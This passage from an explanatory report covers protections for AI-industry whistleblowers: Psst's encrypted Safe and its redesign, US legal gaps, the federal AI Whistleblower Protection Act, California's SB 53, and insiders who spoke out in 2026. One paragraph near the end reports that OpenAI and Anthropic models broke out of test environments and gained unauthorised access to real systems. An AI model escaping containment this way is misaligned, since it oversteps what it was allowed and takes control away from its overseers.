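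Gibson told TIME that Microsoft couldn't immediately tell who had supplied the information because several former employees were involved. That may well have protected the others, but it did much less for Alpine, who published her criticism under her own name in *I loved my job at Microsoft, but I had to resign* (Alpine, 2024). The case supports Gibson's view that a group can share the burden. It also suggests that workers can form such a group without an escrow when the company lets them discuss the subject openly. Even at Microsoft, that openness had limits. Democracy Now!'s *Against Tech Oligarchy* (2026) reports that the company pushed out JS Tan, another employee, after he objected to its ties with fossil fuel companies.

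Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, is Psst's best-known client since the Safe opened. He sued WhatsApp's owner, Meta, in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* reports his allegations that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers were taking over 100,000 users' accounts a day. Meta dismissed him, citing poor performance. Baig calls that a pretext and points out that, less than two months before the dismissal, he had told Mark Zuckerberg that he had reported the company to the SEC.

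In March 2026 a judge dismissed Baig's retaliation claim but allowed him to try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains that he had not shown that his reports concerned violations covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report certain kinds of corporate fraud. The judge did not decide whether WhatsApp was secure. By October Baig was on the fourth version of his complaint. Meta asked the court to dismiss it permanently, arguing that he still hadn't shown that the managers responsible knew about his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

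Psst advised Baig on his disclosure and found him an employment lawyer who took the case at no cost to him. This help was valuable but traditional. He sued alone and under his own name, and no public account of the case mentions a match. As head of security, he could also see far more than one piece of the information. Psst's two most prominent tech cases therefore show that its lawyers and media advisers are useful, but don't test the argument about scattered information.

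### The decryption key and the redesign

Frightened people who use the Safe must also trust a small organisation. TIME pointed out that a Psst lawyer has the decryption key, so an opponent could sue Psst to try to obtain it. Legal privilege protects deposits only against opponents who respect legal norms. The Safe runs in a web browser, which makes it slightly easier to attack than an app such as Signal. People who eventually speak out may still face retaliation, even if they do so as a group.

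Gibson accepts these limits but argues that the status quo is riskier. That is a good answer for someone who would have spoken anyway, perhaps by emailing a reporter from the office. It is weaker for people who would have stayed silent, whom Psst wants to attract, because silence is safer for them than any deposit. Psst can soften the consequences of speaking a little. AIWI's *Psst.org* says Psst can help with legal fees, living expenses and mental health support, case by case, though its defence fund is small.

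A company might also use matching to look for leaks. A loyal employee could deposit a made-up concern and ask to be contacted if it matched another. If Psst called, the company would learn that another employee had reported something similar, even if Psst named nobody. Lawyers who read both reports might spot the fake, and no company is known to have tried this.

Psst has been working on a new version with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab. Nora Trapp, who described the project for the lab, says it is meant to let workers prove where they work without revealing who they are, and to let several people report together without exposing the first to come forward.

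The team built several prototypes for proving employment. In one, the worker sends a randomly generated grocery list from a work email account to a personal one, which looks to the employer like a shopping reminder. The company's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature, and the worker uploads the email to prove that it came from a company account. Another prototype recognises the company's network while disguising the worker's connection as a visit to an ordinary website. This second prototype doesn't fit well with Psst's own advice, since the Safe tells people on a work network to leave.

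The matching prototype limits when the decryption key can be used. The worker's device encrypts the report and splits it into fragments, which go to servers run by different organisations. The servers release their fragments only when enough matching reports have arrived. Psst's lawyers would still have a key, but they could not decrypt the report before then. A company that won the key in court would also need fragments from several other organisations to read the report.

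This design still matches reports by organisation and subject, so it could fail to match Ana and Ben, as the present system might. Gibson has sketched a version in which a closed language model would match reports, and a lawyer would see a report only after a match. If the model compared the reports themselves, it might connect a missing test result with a premature letter. Psst has advertised for an engineer to build the next Safe with secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden even from the people who run the machine. In early December 2026, Psst was still promising pattern recognition in "upcoming versions" on its *Safe* page.

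## 2025 to 2026: Legal protection, company policies and Back Channel

Workers who go public, even as a group, still need legal protection from retaliation. US law usually protects them only if they report illegal conduct.

### The legal gap

No general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as aviation, nuclear power and mining, and for financial wrongdoing. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes California's general whistleblower statute as the most important protection for AI workers, because most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there. The statute covers reports to the government or within the company, but only reports of lawbreaking. A few states, including New York and Illinois, also protect warnings about serious dangers to public health or safety.

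In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose internal tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to bypass, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a crime in this, but it is far from clear that the company has broken any law. An employee fired for confidentially giving the results to a government agency might have no legal claim.

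The employee could try to present the danger as securities fraud by arguing that the company misled investors about its safety commitments. But Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that if a company made no public commitments, its employees would not have this argument.

### What Psst and its partners asked for

Psst issued that report with three other groups, including the one now called AIWI. Two of its five authors, Gibson and Kristin Brown, worked for Psst. Scorah was not an author, so the report shows her organisation's position rather than her own. It asks for a law with seven parts:

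1. Employers may not stop staff from telling the government about lawbreaking, significant risks to the public or broken public commitments.
2. Employers may not retaliate against people who make such reports, whether to the government or internally.
3. The protection also covers contractors, interns, unpaid advisers and people who help whistleblowers.
4. NDAs and arbitration agreements cannot override these rights.
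5. Workers may share trade secrets with oversight bodies, but not with the public.
6. Workers may go to federal court if the government has not decided their complaint within 180 days.
7. Companies must tell workers about their rights.

The third part would protect organisations like Psst, because it covers anyone who connects a whistleblower with legal or technical support. The sixth is based on experience in aviation, where the Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by John Barnett, who had raised concerns at Boeing. After three more years of delays, he died by suicide before his deposition was finished.

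Wilson and colleagues, like Pierson, use Boeing to argue for collective disclosure. They add that the company would have found it harder to dismiss its whistleblowers if they had come forward as a group. This is plausible, but they give no example of it happening.

### The federal bill and California's SB 53

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and other U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would close much of the gap. The bill covers current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law, a security flaw that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with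 the power to deal with the problem.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under the same procedure as in aviation. After 180 days without a decision, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Workers who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Workers could not waive these rights by contract.

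Under this bill, Ana, the tester in the earlier example, could tell a regulator about the missing test result without identifying a broken law, as long as she reasonably believed that her company was ignoring a specific danger. But Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, so it would not cover the part of Psst's work that Scorah knows best.

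California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but its threshold is much higher. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The cyberattacks that Bullock and Arnold imagine would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, so a warning about them might not qualify. Late amendments also narrowed who is eligible for protection, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

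SB 53 may help more people indirectly. It requires AI companies to be more open about safety, and a company that ignores these requirements breaks state law. California's general whistleblower statute already protects employees who report such violations.

The federal bill has made little progress despite having support. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker updated in June 2026, shows no action since the Senate referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups backing the bill, and in 2025 Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry.

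In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved another. It is unclear whether either version includes the amendment. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the protections have become law.

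Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, want Congress to pass them but see three gaps. The first is that a company would face no penalty for writing an NDA that a worker could defeat in court. A government report in March 2026 found that broad NDAs deter employees who don't know that courts would not enforce them. The SEC's stronger rule treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself. Such rules depend on the regulator to enforce them, though, and the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the SEC now gives this one less priority.

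The second gap is that unpaid outside researchers, who do some of the safety testing, would have no protection if a company cut off their access. Third, the text leaves unclear whether clawing back equity counts as retaliation. Kokotajlo could therefore face the same threat again and have to wait for a court to decide whether it was legal.

### Trade secrets and internal reporting

LawAI gives good reasons to limit what whistleblowers may disclose. If the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's engineers. Public disclosures could also help criminals or foreign powers reproduce a dangerous capability.

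The federal bill deals with this by protecting only reports to the government or within the company. Wilson and colleagues add that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret, even if the testing method is. They also say there are few known cases of whistleblowers harming a company by revealing its trade secrets.

That is a good answer for reports to the government, but the bill may not protect people who disclose trade secrets to report a danger that breaks no law. Under existing federal law, people can confidentially show trade secrets to officials or a lawyer without liability, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Wilson and colleagues want to extend this immunity to serious risks that involve no violation. The bill does not do this, and it protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure. A company could therefore argue that Ana had no right to give a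 regulator secret test results about such a risk, or even to show them to Psst's lawyers.

Protecting only reports made through government channels would also leave out much of what Scorah wants, because the public would learn about a danger only if officials acted on the report or published it.

Companies also object that employees should raise most concerns internally first. Debevoise advises employers that a whistleblower may have a valid concern but not know about the competing considerations behind a decision. Managers can also fix a problem without exposing any secrets. Most whistleblowers seem to accept this order. About three-quarters of the people who have received SEC awards tried to raise their concerns internally first, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that almost all of its writer's sources had tried an official channel before they came to him. The main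 disagreement is about what workers may do when the company ignores them.

It is also hard to know whether internal channels are safe. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the case may discourage her former colleagues from raising concerns internally.

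In July 2025, AIWI began campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, along with figures on how staff use the channels and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Transformer criticised the policy for offering few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Around December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. OpenAI had not committed to publishing any figures.

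Another AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Published policies let workers compare what companies promise, but they would need the figures to judge whether a company keeps its promises.

### Who spoke out in 2026

Several insiders criticised AI companies under their own names in 2026, which is evidence against the broadest version of Scorah's claim that companies keep insiders quiet. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, warning that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). In October he told the New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless" (*‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*,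 Jamaica Observer, 2026).

Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with the researcher who resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the company's more senior employees were more worried. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. They spoke as a group without using an information escrow.

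But Anthropic had dropped its non-disparagement terms in 2024, so Coxon's case may show that removing such terms works. He and his colleagues also published mostly opinions and forecasts. An engineer who wanted to publish an internal test result would still have to worry about confidentiality agreements and trade secret law.

Some Google employment contracts still forbade public criticism of the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, had signed one, but she resigned publicly in the autumn and criticised the company's military contracts. In November, Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) reported that her colleagues had then checked their own contracts and found similar lifetime non-disparagement clauses. A Google executive reportedly told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees.

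The Google case shows that OpenAI's 2024 reforms did not spread to the whole industry, and that one person's refusal can lead others to discover what they have signed, as Kokotajlo's did. But the clause did not stop Liguori from speaking, and she had worked on energy, not the military projects she criticised. Her case is therefore weak evidence of whether people with direct knowledge of those projects feel able to speak. Google's reported promise leaves current staff uncertain about their own position.

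The case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, is better evidence that a contract can silence someone. In November she gave the annual Orwell lecture in London and argued that technology companies buy silence from insiders who could warn the public about AI. "The people who know are on the inside," she said, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. She could not discuss her memoir because Meta had obtained an arbitration ruling against her. Meta calls her lawsuit a ploy to sell more copies of the book.

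Her argument is very close to Scorah's, but her own case concerns Facebook's conduct. On AI, she was arguing about other people's contracts rather than reporting what she had seen. The British government planned to limit NDAs so that victims of crime or workplace harassment could speak, and she wanted it to go further. Like California's 2021 law, those limits would not obviously help an engineer worried about a danger that broke no law.

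In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These announcements weaken the claim that the public depends on insiders for such information, although the companies could hardly have counted on secrecy once their models had reached other organisations' systems. An insider might also have warned people earlier. Sayidali and colleagues consider whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the danger and told the government, and conclude that this is unclear.

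### Back Channel

Scorah's newest organisation, Back Channel, which she founded with Petras, is more concerned with what happens to insiders' information than with protecting the insiders. Back Channel argues on its website that accountability groups, funders and workers inside AI companies are "working in silos", so they duplicate each other's work and fall behind the industry. A researcher with a hypothesis, for example, has "no way to find the insider who could test it". The text is unsigned, so the wording is not necessarily Scorah's own.

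Back Channel has three parts:

- **The AI Accountability Codex** is a shared, AI-powered knowledge base. It is meant to show groups what others have already done and show funders where the gaps are.
- **Back Channel**, which has the same name as the organisation, introduces people to each other privately.
- **Change Channel** helps funders find projects that several groups could run together, so that the groups share money instead of competing for it.

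Psst starts with a worker who has something to report, then looks for a lawyer, a matching worker or a journalist, whereas Back Channel could start with someone who needs the information. A researcher who suspected that Ana's company was leaving failed tests out of its reports could look for someone like her, and might understand the results better than a reporter would. This could help with a weakness in Scorah's earlier approach, since outsiders often need both documents and expertise to judge a technical warning. Coxon's posts, for example, reached a huge audience but gave other researchers little to check.

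The approach could also expose insiders to more risk. Psst tries to bring deposits under legal privilege, but a conversation with a researcher or funder would not normally be privileged, and the federal bill would not protect it either. A company might accuse the researcher of encouraging an employee to break a contract. Back Channel promises private and secure introductions, but its website does not explain how it would check who members are or protect an insider's identity.

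The website also gives no figures on duplicated work. Psst, AIWI and The Signals Network offer overlapping help to whistleblowers, which somewhat supports the diagnosis. But such groups already cooperate on some things, including the report that Psst issued with its partners and the letter supporting the federal bill.

Back Channel describes itself as "now forming" and is inviting early members to shape the Codex. It has announced no introductions, grants or joint projects. It is unclear whether Scorah still works at Psst. Tech Policy Press says she "previously" co-founded it, which could mean she has left or only that Psst came before Back Channel.
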